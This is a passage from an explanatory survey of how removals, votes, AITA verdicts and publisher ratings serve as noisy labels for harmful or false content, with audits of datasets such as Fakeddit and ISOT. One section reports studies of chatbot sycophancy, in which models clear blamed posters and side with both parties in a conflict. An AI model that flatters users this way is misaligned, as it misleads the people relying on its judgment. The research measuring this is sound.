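or 5.75%. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly redrawn comments and annotations to see how much the result depended on the sample. Across all 97 subreddits, this produced the estimates given earlier: 6.25% for 2016–17 (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 7.1%) and 4.28% for December 2020 (2.5% to 6.3%), when they had fewer annotations.

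In the first period, this amounts to nearly 16 million violations that stayed up. Moderators removed 4.86% of all violations in that period and 10.54% in December 2020. Removal therefore had a recall of about 5% to 11% for comments that break site-wide norms.

Some of these comments may have stayed up because moderators saw nothing wrong with them. The norms cover vulgar slurs and telling someone they are too sensitive, and some subreddits allow vulgar or sexual comments. About half of the violations that stayed up in 2016–17 were personal attacks, and another 30% were inflammatory political claims.

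Moderators also missed some kinds of violation much more often than others. In 2016–17, they removed 35% of links to pornography and 26% of comments abusing or criticising moderators, but only about 4% of comments with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. The chance that a harmful comment is labelled harmful therefore depends heavily on its content, which violates the condition of class-conditional noise. A model trained on these removals would learn to rate an insult to a moderator as much more likely to be harmful than an insult to women.

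If 4% to 6% of kept comments break a norm, a random sample of them labelled harmless contains far fewer wrong labels than a sample of removed comments labelled harmful. Researchers can reduce the errors further by choosing subreddits where violations are rare. Only 0.9% of kept comments in r/AskHistorians broke a macro norm, compared with 14.5% in r/politics, and violations were generally rarer where there were more moderators for each comment. The error rate also depends on how harm is defined, since Ye and colleagues judged a fifth of kept comments offensive.

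### When moderators overrule each other

A dataset of removed and kept comments shows only the outcome of moderation. A *moderation log* records each approval and removal and which moderator or bot made it, so it can show whether moderators disagreed. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 subreddits, ending in November 2022. The logs contain about 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments.

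The data includes only subreddits that chose to publish their moderation logs. Most of the 24 were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy, r/socialism and r/moderatepolitics. Moderators who publish their decisions may be more careful than others, or may face more arguments about them, so the results are not representative of Reddit.

Alipour and colleagues call a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposing actions on it. For example, AutoModerator might remove a comment because of a forbidden word, a person might restore it, and another might remove it again. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions, which the paper describes as one case in seven. But each dispute needs at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions in disputes can belong to at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of all comments.

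Moderators did not necessarily agree about the other 92%. There were only about 570,000 more actions than comments, so at least 85% of the comments had a single action in the log, and no second moderator recorded an opinion on them. The logs record how often moderators overruled each other, which may be much less often than they would have disagreed if two of them had judged every comment independently.

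Bots took 44.1% of all actions. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. The 87% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that bots took part in only 46% of disputes. The direction of the corrections is clearer, since bots that acted first in a dispute removed the comment 95% of the time, while people who acted first approved it 69% of the time.

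Many of the bots' mistakes came from matching words regardless of meaning. AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. It removed a joke about body fat because the joke used a mocking word for Europeans that was on a list of racist terms. People often restored such comments, but not everywhere. In political subreddits, moderators rarely objected when AutoModerator removed comments in which users called themselves idiots, so an undisputed removal can still be a mistake.

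When two human moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer than the one who made it. This supports using the last action as the label, as Alipour and colleagues do, although seniority could also simply give someone the confidence to overrule a colleague. In datasets built by checking each comment only once, the label also depends on when the check happened. A comment that a bot removed would count as kept only if a person restored it before the check.

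Almost 40% of the comments, far more than the disputes affected, were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. A friendly remark and a threat in the same thread would then get the same label, regardless of what either text contained. Excluding replies to removed comments, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues did, only partly solves this. If moderators take down a post with everything beneath it, direct replies to the post have no removed comment above them, so they would remain in the data.

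Researchers often cannot filter out such cases by reason, because only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a reason that could be interpreted. With thread-level reviews excluded, trolling was the reason given in nearly 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and organised raids from other subreddits were also more common in disputed cases, while formatting and spam were more common in undisputed ones. Moderators were most consistent about rules that have little to do with harm, which makes their decisions less useful as harm labels.

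### Can a language model settle the disputes?

Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a comment and the name, description and rules of its subreddit, then asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They used 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of final approvals and removals. The table shows the macro-F1 of three of the models. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

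| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Llama 70B, the best model overall, did no better than guessing when people had disagreed with each other, and not much better on undisputed human decisions (0.61). The models did nearly as well on disputes involving bots, probably because a person reading the comment could easily see the bot's mistake.

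These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so some of the failures may no longer occur. But part of the problem lies in the labels. The researchers also trained a classifier on the final decisions and measured how much reading the text improved its predictions over knowing only how common removals were. The text helped less in disputes between people, and in undisputed cases involving a bot, than in undisputed human decisions. One comment, removed after people disagreed about it, was a cheerful remark about buying shares that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" Even a better model could not tell from these words whether a moderator had cleared the thread or the user had broken a rule elsewhere.

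### Are other readers more consistent?

Crowd workers can be inconsistent too, so paying them to label comments may not solve the problem of unreliable moderator decisions. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes a dataset that Assenmacher and colleagues made in 2021 from 85,000 comments on the site of the Rheinische Post, a German newspaper. The dataset contains the moderators' decisions and five crowd workers' judgments of each comment. The workers' agreement with each other was only 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

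Experts who work together can agree much more closely. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), professional moderators, researchers and other specialists labelled comments from other German newspapers for hate speech. Twelve of them labelled a subset of about 15,000 comments under a lead moderator's supervision, and their agreement was 0.61 on a version of kappa for several annotators.

These figures do not show that moderators are three times as reliable as crowd workers, because the two groups read different comments under different instructions. Neither figure measures how often the workers agreed with the moderators. The experts were also applying a definition of hate speech for a dataset, not deciding what to publish. The two professional moderators in the study that Sang and Stanton cite reached only 0.46. Training and supervision probably improve consistency, but removal datasets rarely record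 whether the moderators had either.

On Pleroma, a network of independently run servers for posting short messages, users can put content warnings on their own posts. Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, compared these warnings with Perspective's toxicity scores for 9.9 million posts. Users had put warnings on 5.4% of the posts, and Perspective rated 12.15% as toxic. The kappa between the two was 0.01, so a warning was almost no help in predicting whether Perspective would rate a post as toxic.

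The warnings may still have been right. Some users put them on links to news about war, which can upset readers without being rude to anyone. Perspective's ratings also reflect a particular definition of harm. It rated 81% of the posts on one adult-themed server as toxic, mainly because people there were talking about sex.

### What a model trained on removals predicts

Researchers have nevertheless trained models on removals with apparent success. *SLM-Mod* (2024) used 5,000 removed and 5,000 kept comments from each of 15 popular subreddits in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data. For each subreddit, the researchers trained small language models on 80% of the comments and tested them on the rest. The small models did better than much larger ones such as GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the subreddit's removals.

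The small models' advantage over GPT-4o is that they were trained on thousands of the subreddit's past decisions, including decisions about harmless comments. They are unlikely to be better at recognising harm. Comparisons by Kim and colleagues support this explanation. Models trained on a single subreddit's removals had an average F1 of 0.81, while the same kind of model trained on pooled removals without subreddit labels averaged 0.73. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given the subreddit's name and 0.56 without it.

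The gap was widest where the local rules were most unusual. In r/fantasyfootball, the model trained on the subreddit's removals scored 0.82 and ChatGPT scored 0.32. Giving ChatGPT the official rules raised its score only to 0.48, which suggests that the moderators were also enforcing unwritten criteria. LlamaGuard2, which was built to screen chatbot inputs and outputs for unsafe content, scored at most 0.27 on average across subreddits. That score is a very poor measure of whether LlamaGuard2 recognises harm, because the model would lose marks for failing to flag a harmless question about someone's fantasy team that moderators had removed.

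Ye and colleagues' sample of errors shows more directly what such models learn. Their classifier trained on removals flagged 486 of the 1,000 removed comments, and the offensiveness classifier labelled 339 of those (70%) inoffensive. The model had therefore probably learned to recognise mostly spam, self-promotion and other rule-breaking rather than abuse. It could help a moderator enforce all of a subreddit's rules, but a researcher who used it to count toxic comments would mostly be counting comments that aren't toxic.

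The published scores overstate how well classifiers would predict even removal on a live site, because the tests usually contain as many removed comments as kept ones. On English comments, Ye and colleagues' best classifier had a macro-F1 of 62% with balanced data but 49.7% at the natural rate of removal, where a program that never removed anything would have scored 49.5%.

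## What do votes measure?

A vote total can combine the reactions of thousands of readers, but only readers who have seen a text can vote on it. A removal usually records one decision by a moderator or a program.

### What goes into a score

A comment's score on Reddit is its up-votes minus its down-votes, plus one for the author's automatic up-vote. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) reports that Reddit asks users to vote on whether a comment contributes to the conversation and is on topic. Nothing enforces this, and users sometimes vote on whether they agree. Even users who follow the instructions are not judging harm, since they may down-vote a harmless comment for being off-topic or up-vote an insulting one for making a relevant point.

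The score also depends on how many people saw the comment. Earlier comments have had longer to collect votes, and comments with more votes tend to rank higher, so more people see them and can vote on them. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports that popular Reddit threads often had thousands of comments, of which the site displayed only the top 200 by default. Most comments in the study's sample never received a vote.

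Suppose someone posts the same comment in a forum for hunters and one for animal rights campaigners. The comment defends hunting and calls people who oppose it idiots. In each forum 100 people vote, and 20 of them downvote the comment for the insult. The other 80 vote on whether they agree with it. Three quarters of the hunters agree, and so do one quarter of the campaigners. The table also shows a polite version, where all 100 people vote on whether they agree.

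| Comment defending hunting | Forum | Up-votes | Down-votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | Hunters | 60 | 40 | 21 |
| Insulting | Campaigners | 20 | 80 | −59 |
| Polite | Hunters | 75 | 25 | 51 |
| Polite | Campaigners | 25 | 75 | −49 |

The insult lowers the score in both forums, so the votes carry some information about harm. But a rule that labels comments with negative scores as harmful would miss the insulting comment in the hunters' forum and flag the polite one in the campaigners' forum. If the insulting comment were posted late in the hunters' thread and only ten people voted on it, in the same proportions, its score would be 3 instead of 21.

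A harmless comment's chance of being labelled harmful depends on the opinion it expresses, so these errors are not class-conditional. Restricting the dataset to one forum would not fix this. Among the hunters, a polite comment against hunting would score −49 if three quarters of voters disagreed with it, far below the score of the insulting comment they liked.

### The effect of one early vote

Votes can also influence later votes. This is hard to detect in ordinary data, because a good comment attracts up-votes both early and late. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor therefore ran a randomised experiment, published in 2013 as *Social influence bias*. It covered 101,281 comments over five months on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name. Some comments got one artificial up-vote right after posting, others got one artificial down-vote, and the rest got neither. According to Smithsonian Magazine's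 *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the largest group had 95,290 comments, which leaves only about 6,000 for the other two combined.

MIT News reports that an artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by an average of 25%. Down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they also prompted other readers to "correct" them with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers found that up-votes attracted more up-votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Earlier up-votes would therefore affect vote-based labels more for political comments than for comments about economics or IT.

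Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team concluded the artificial votes had changed people's opinions of the comments, and found little evidence that they had changed who voted, for example by attracting more generous readers. Greater visibility is also an unlikely explanation, because the site ranked comments by how recent they were, according to Glenski and Weninger.

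Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect rank. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program selected a new post every two minutes and randomly gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. They recorded each score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

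| Experiment | Artificial vote | Change in average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | Up | +25% |
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | Down | No clear change |
| Glenski and Weninger, 93,019 posts | Up | +11.02% |
| Glenski and Weninger, 93,019 posts | Down | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, 96,486 comments | Up | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger, 96,486 comments | Down | −37.4% |

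Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility, since an up-vote moves a post up the page. They suggest that in long threads a single down-vote may have pushed a comment out of the 200 that readers saw by default, but they could not check this because they did not record the comments' positions.

The result for comments is less reliable than the result for posts. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of receiving an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, but 35,704 received an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 no vote. Chance would typically produce differences of a few hundred, so either the assignment did not work as described or more comments went missing from some groups than from others. If the missing comments differed from the rest, the 37.4% figure could be too high or too low.

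Even a small change in score can change a label that depends on a cut-off. At least half of the posts in the experiment ended with a score of 2 or less. Blumer and Kleinberg count a comment as down-voted if its score is 0 or lower, so a single down-vote is enough if nobody else votes.

### Do low scores pick out toxic comments?

Blumer and Kleinberg compared down-votes with Perspective toxicity scores on 123 million comments by about a million Reddit users. The most active users had the highest averages on both measures. Users who joined in the site's early years tended to improve on both measures the longer they stayed, while later users tended to get worse. The change came around 2013 for toxicity and 2015 for down-votes.

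This suggests that down-votes contain some information about toxicity when averaged over many comments, though they are weak evidence about any single comment. Both averages could also have risen because people argued more about divisive subjects. The pattern may depend on the cut-off too. One passage reports similar results for stricter cut-offs, down to a score of −10, but another reports that the trends reversed over time only with the mildest of these.

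On Dissenter, a service whose members comment and vote on web pages, low votes were a poor guide to toxicity. *Reading In-Between the Lines* (2020) compared the votes on 588,000 pages with Perspective's toxicity scores for the comments about them. Pages with negative totals generally had more toxic comments than pages with positive totals, but average toxicity was highest for pages with a total of zero. Most of those pages, about 415,000, had no votes. Labelling only down-voted pages as toxic would therefore have missed many of the worst discussions. Members were also voting on the pages rather than the comments, and the paper suggests that they may have voted pages down because they disagreed with them.

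Perspective's scores are predictions, and direct comparisons of votes with people's harm labels are hard to find. Some datasets, such as Civil Comments, contain the data needed to make one. For *Ruddit* (2021), annotators compared Reddit comments with each other to rate how offensive each one was. The ratings were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.88 between separate halves of the annotations, so a researcher could compare them with the comments' vote scores.

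### Votes on who was in the wrong

On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with a verdict such as YTA ("You're the Asshole") or NTA ("Not the Asshole"). Because these users are answering a moral question, their verdicts are closer to harm labels than ordinary up-votes are. However, they are judging the behaviour in the story, not the text. A polite, remorseful account of cruelty to a friend could get a unanimous YTA even if nothing in the text is harmful.

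*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 of these stories, posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts. It counts each direct reply as one verdict, however many up-votes it had, and ignores replies to other replies. People may still have read earlier verdicts before writing their own.

| Label in the dataset | Abbreviation | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
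| Author is wrong | YTA | 29.8% |
| Other person is wrong | NTA | 54.4% |
| Everybody is wrong | ESH | 4.8% |
| Nobody is wrong | NAH | 8.9% |
| More information needed | INFO | 2.1% |

Translating abbreviations into labels can change their meaning. In one story, the author says "Sorry, not interested" to a door-to-door salesperson and closes the door. All seven verdicts were NTA, so the dataset records the salesperson as in the wrong, although the story doesn't mention the salesperson doing anything wrong. The seven people may have meant only that the author had done nothing wrong.

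The median story has eight verdicts, which is too few to settle a close case. Suppose 60% of the community would blame the author. Eight members chosen at random would produce a majority against the author only 59% of the time. They would tie 23% of the time and clear the author 17%.

Lourie and colleagues try to predict this disagreement. They estimate that even a predictor that knew exactly how the community would divide on each story would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.71 against the verdicts. The best model they tested scored about 0.31, and people scored 0.49. They say they aim to predict how a community would judge an act, not to prescribe what is right, and they warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

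### Testing chatbots against Reddit's verdicts

More recent work uses these verdicts to test language models for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 posts labelled YTA and 2,000 labelled NTA, with the top comment as "a proxy for ground truth". Unlike the count in *Scruples*, this method lets one comment decide the label, so an early comment that collected up-votes quickly could outweigh many later ones.

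When eight models could answer only YTA or NTA, they cleared an average of 44% of the authors whom Reddit had blamed. GPT-4o cleared 52% and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 18%. But Gemini also blamed 47% of the authors whom Reddit had cleared, compared with GPT-4o's 5%. Some of the difference between the models may therefore reflect how strict each one was rather than how much it flattered users.

The paper says that the verdicts are not definitive and may reflect the views of Reddit's users. It cites complaints that the subreddit clears too many people and others that its users are too harsh. Among posters whom Reddit had blamed, models were more likely than average to blame those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The paper found a weaker form of the same pattern in Reddit's own verdicts, so closer agreement with Reddit would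 not remove a model's gender bias.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, relies less on the verdicts being right. One test compares each model's replies to 2,000 YTA posts with the top human comment on each post. GPT-4o judged whether each reply comforted the poster, avoided clear guidance or accepted the poster's framing. On average, 11 models did these things 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters.

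The human side of this comparison is unusual. The sample includes only posts whose authors the community blamed, and each human reply is the one voters liked best, on a forum where people go for blunt verdicts. Part of the 46-point gap could come from the difference between ordinary politeness and the style that wins votes there.

Another test gives models both sides of a conflict. From 2,000 NTA posts, GPT-4o selected those where the other person was clearly at fault and rewrote each story from that person's point of view, which produced 1,591 pairs. On average, models answered NTA to both versions in 48% of pairs, with rates from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-8B. These rates may not hold for newer models.

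This is a much better test of sycophancy, because a model that only disagrees with Reddit's morals should still blame one of the two people. The test requires that someone in the conflict was at fault, since a model could consistently clear both sides if nobody was. The rewritten story must also keep the facts that made that person blameworthy. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) checked the pairs and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

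Cheng and colleagues call the crowd's judgments a "pragmatic baseline" that reflects Reddit's viewpoints and, more broadly, Western and American norms. Other researchers have begun to reuse the labels. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 YTA posts and 1,000 pairs from the benchmark to compare a model's replies in its ordinary chat interface with its replies through the API. Mistaken verdicts should matter less in this design, because they affect both sets of replies in much the same way.

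### Choosing between two answers

Votes can also show which of two texts readers preferred. Developers use pairs ranked this way to train *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour higher-scoring ones. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply directly to the same post.

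A simple comparison of scores would favour whoever answered first. Stanford's description of the dataset therefore explains that a comment counts as preferred only if it has a higher score despite being written later. Suppose that one answer appears at 9:00 and finishes with a score of 40, while another appears at 11:00 and finishes with 60. The second had less time to collect votes, so the pair goes into the dataset. If the scores were reversed, the first answer might have won because of its two-hour start, and the pair would be left out. (One line in the description states the timing rule the other way round, but the rest of the page, including the definitions of the data fields, supports this version.)

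Comparing two comments on the same post also removes the largest differences between forums, since both comments had roughly the same potential readers. But the votes can still reflect those readers' opinions. In r/changemyview, one of the subreddits included, people debate their beliefs, and a later comment could outscore an earlier one because more voters shared its conclusion.

The timing rule doesn't guarantee equal visibility either. If the 11:00 answer gets two quick up-votes and moves above the 9:00 answer, more people may see it for the rest of the day. Stanford cites the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues as evidence that public scores influence voters, and acknowledges that the labels may differ from what people would choose independently.

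A model trained on all the pairs predicted the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, as when a model trained on cooking preferences is applied to questions about cars. Such a model probably learns, in part, a particular community's taste or subject knowledge.

These preferences are about helpfulness, and Stanford says that the dataset is "not intended for use in harm-minimization". The selection rules make it especially unsuitable for that purpose. Both comments must have a score of at least 2, which excludes comments that readers mostly voted down, and the subreddits were chosen partly for being well moderated. The preferred comment also isn't necessarily more accurate.

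### The case for votes

The best argument for votes is that they combine many judgments. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a comment and decides independently. A single voter would be wrong 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 voters would be wrong only about 2% of the time. No researcher could afford to pay 101 annotators to label each of a million comments.

Herding weakens this argument because voters who follow the score add little new information. Shared opinions weaken it further. If most hunters vote down any criticism of hunting, asking more hunters will only make the wrong answer more certain. Still, herding does not make votes worthless. Sinan Aral, a researcher on the 2013 experiment, told MIT News that the team was arguing for systems designed to account for how crowds behave, not against combining crowds' opinions.

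Herding may also be weaker when people have other ways to judge quality. *Culling the herd* (2016), a randomised experiment with "likes" on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that ratings are more reliable when customers can find out about a product elsewhere. Regulars on a cooking or engineering forum may be in a similar position, because they can judge an answer from experience. They may also recognise a joke or a coded insult that a hired annotator would miss, although they won't necessarily vote against the insult.

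Unlike removals, votes can also show how strongly people feel or how divided they are. When Lourie and colleagues trained a model on the full split of verdicts instead of only the most common one, its macro-F1 rose from 0.278 to 0.346. Stanford trained one model on all pairs of cooking answers and another only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score. The second model did better on most close pairs, despite having fewer examples.

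What votes measure also depends on what voters are asked. A score meant to reward useful answers is a reasonable guide to usefulness, which is one reason developers also use up-votes to choose training text for language models. Crowd ratings of whether a post is misleading come much closer to measuring harm than votes on whether a comment adds to the conversation.

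## Does labelling news by its publisher detect falsehood?

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives a Daily Mail article as an example of a wrong label. The article, published on 6 September 2018, reported that Roy Moore, a failed candidate for the US Senate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. It was reliable and closely resembled what outlets such as the BBC published that day. But a dataset labelled by publisher marks it as unreliable, because Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose volunteers rate news outlets, gave the Daily Mail a low grade for factual reporting.

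### From an outlet's rating to an article's label

For *NELA-GT-2019*, Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2020) collected about 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources by scraping the sources' feeds twice a day throughout 2019. They looked up each source in seven places: MBFC, Pew Research Center, Wikipedia, OpenSources, AllSides, BuzzFeed News and PolitiFact. Some of these assess reliability and others political bias. About 79% of the sources had a rating from at least one of them.

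The dataset's combined label uses only MBFC, which had rated 76% of the sources. It follows a simple rule:

| MBFC's judgment of the outlet | Label on every article |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience site | Unreliable |
| Low or very low factual reporting | Unreliable |
| Mixed factual reporting | Mixed |
| High or very high factual reporting | Reliable |

Labelling by publisher marks a correct football result from a conspiracy site as "unreliable" and a mistaken story from a highly rated newspaper as "reliable". The rating may also describe the outlet at a different time from when the article was published. By 2019 OpenSources had closed, and Pew and BuzzFeed News had stopped updating their lists, so Gruppi and colleagues carried over the old ratings.

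Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, checked how well publisher labels match individual articles. They read 157 articles from publishers of different types and political leanings, and judged whether each article, taken alone, broke the norms of journalism. They found 30 that were probably or almost certainly not credible, 26 of them from publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check classes as questionable or as promoting conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

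A low rating is therefore informative, but it can be wrong about most of an outlet's articles. The paper doesn't give the number of articles from each type of publisher. If the low-rated publishers supplied half of the sample, about a third of their articles were not credible. The true share of false articles could be higher, because a well-written falsehood can follow every visible norm of journalism. The misinformation on the conspiracy and pseudoscience sites was almost entirely about the subjects for which MBFC had marked them down.

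### Subreddits as publishers

*r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) applied the same method to Reddit, with subreddits in place of publishers. Its dataset has 1,063,106 posts from 22 sources, written between 2008 and 2019. All posts from a source share one label.

| Label | Examples of sources |
|---|---|
| True | r/usnews, r/upliftingnews, r/mildlyinteresting |
| Satire | r/theonion, r/fakealbumcovers |
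| Misleading content | r/propagandaposters, r/savedyouaclick, r/fakefacts |
| False connection | r/pareidolia, r/confusing_perspective |
| Imposter content | Two subreddits of posts generated by bots |
| Manipulated content | Edited images in the comments of r/photoshopbattles |

A simpler version of the labels counts everything except the first row as fake, but few of these posts are meant to deceive. Pareidolia, for example, is the tendency to see faces in objects, and a photograph of a house that seems to be smiling is not misinformation. The simpler labels also count every story in r/usnews as true, though the forum gathers stories from many news sites.

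To reduce labelling errors, Nakamura and colleagues relied on moderators to remove posts that broke a subreddit's rules, and dropped posts with a score below 1. They also read ten random posts from each candidate subreddit and rejected the subreddit if any of the ten did not fit its theme. This test is weak, since a subreddit where 10% of posts are off theme would pass about 35% of the time. It also doesn't check whether the posts are true.

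Two of the researchers then independently sorted 150 pairs of text and image into the six categories. They agreed with a kappa of 0.54, which suggests that the categories are hard to tell apart. Users of the dataset would need to know how often either researcher agreed with the subreddit's label, which this kappa does not measure.

A classifier can do well on Fakeddit just by weighing the individual words in a post's title. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model that does this, and it separated true from fake posts with 86.91% accuracy. The best text-only model in Nakamura and colleagues' original paper, which used the language model BERT, reached 86.44%. The words that helped the simple model most included "psbattle" and "colorized". Nakamura and colleagues had reported deleting these words because they reveal the subreddit, so Zhou and colleagues may have used the uncleaned titles.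 If so, the comparison favours the simple model.

Researchers still use the dataset. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) chose Fakeddit as its real-world benchmark for misinformation that combines text and images.

### An audit of the ISOT corpus

In *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection*, Oshikawa, Qian and Wang (2018) discuss a dataset of 15,500 posts from 32 Facebook pages, 14 about conspiracies and 18 about science, where every post has its page's label. They warn that a model could learn the characteristics of each publisher instead of those of fake news.

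Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, tested whether this had happened with ISOT, a widely used corpus also known as "Fake and Real News". Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it.

Verma started with a classifier that used only the corpus's "subject" field. This field is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for the real articles and always one of six other values for the fake ones, so the classifier labelled every article correctly, for an F1 of 1.000.

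Verma then used the titles and text. Reuters' name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, usually in the opening line. Many articles also appear more than once, and in a random split, 19.37% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set. The table shows how a logistic regression on words and two-word phrases performed when Verma removed these clues.

| Data | F1 |
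|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and text, unchanged | 0.9935 |
| Reuters' name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |
| Both removed, trained on only 543 articles | 0.9334 |
| Both removed, and the 1,000 most telling words deleted | 0.9263 |

Removing the obvious clues to the publisher made little difference, because the two groups of articles differ in many small ways. The words that pointed most strongly to a real article included "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays, all common in newswire writing. Words such as "video", "watch" and "featured image" pointed to a fake one. These words reflect how an organisation writes and formats its articles, so a false report in Reuters style would contain the same clues as a true one.

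### Content and signature

Verma describes this by dividing a document *d* into two parts, *d* = (*s*, *c*). The signature *s* is the publisher's style, formatting and editing, and the content *c* is whatever bears on whether the article is true. A model trained only to predict the label will use whichever part makes prediction easier.

*Mutual information*, written *I*(*s*; *y*), measures how much knowing the signature reduces uncertainty about the label *y*. After duplicates are removed, 46% of the ISOT articles are labelled fake, so each label has almost one bit of uncertainty, about the same as a coin toss. Knowing the publisher removes all of it, because every Reuters article is labelled real and every article from the other outlets is labelled fake.

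Outside the corpus, the signature is much less informative. Suppose that half of the articles people see come from flagged outlets, and that 20% of those articles and 2% of the others are false. The uncertainty about whether an article is false would then be 0.50 bits, and knowing whether its outlet is flagged would reduce that by only 0.07 bits.

As with the forum labels, more data of the same kind would not help. No publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles, so a rule based on style fits the labels as well as a rule based on truth. Verma's next tests show that a larger model does not help either.

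### New topics and new claims

To test classifiers on new topics, Verma trained them on Reuters' political news and three of the fake-news subjects, then tested them on Reuters' world news and the other three. The best simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 on a random split to 0.8067 on the new topics.

Much of that fall occurred because only 12% of the articles in the new test were fake, compared with 46% in the random split. A smaller share of fake articles lowers precision even if the classifier recognises them equally well. When Verma resampled the test to restore the original proportion, F1 was 0.9427. *Average precision*, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. The classifier had therefore lost some of its ability to tell fake articles from real ones, but much less than the raw F1 suggests.

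DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the simple classifier on the random split (0.9993) but far worse on the new topics (0.2592). Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 77% of genuine articles as fake. A standard test on held-out articles about the training topics would not have revealed this problem, because its F1 there was 0.9995. When Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, F1 on the new topics averaged 0.2575.

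The genuine articles in both the training and test sets came from Reuters, so the test included no unfamiliar reliable publisher. DistilBERT had apparently learned to recognise Reuters' political coverage so narrowly that it classified the agency's world news as fake. Verma tested only one pretrained model with one standard training recipe, so larger or newer models might behave differently.

Verma also tried the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that journalists at PolitiFact had checked. Each of the 1,267 test statements has one of six grades of truth, which Verma merged into real and fake. The three models tested had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. None was more accurate than a program that called every statement real, which would have been right 56% of the time.

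This is good evidence that a high score on ISOT does not transfer to judging claims. It is weaker evidence about labelling by publisher, because LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure. Some claims may also be impossible to judge from their wording. Oshikawa and colleagues list a model trained on LIAR's own statements that picked the right one of six grades only 27% of the time from the text alone. They also list a score of 96% from researchers who reduced the grades to two, so it is unclear how much a claim's wording reveals about whether it is true.

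### Publishers the model has never seen

ISOT has only one reliable publisher, so researchers cannot use it to test a model on reliable news from a publisher the model wasn't trained on. The NELA datasets have hundreds of publishers, so researchers can put different publishers in the training and test sets.

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the 2018 version. When they split the articles at random, so that each outlet appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy was 96.9%. When they split by outlet, so that no outlet appeared in both, accuracy fell to 80.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Depending on which outlets they held out, accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across five runs. The model did best on outlets that resembled training outlets with the same label.

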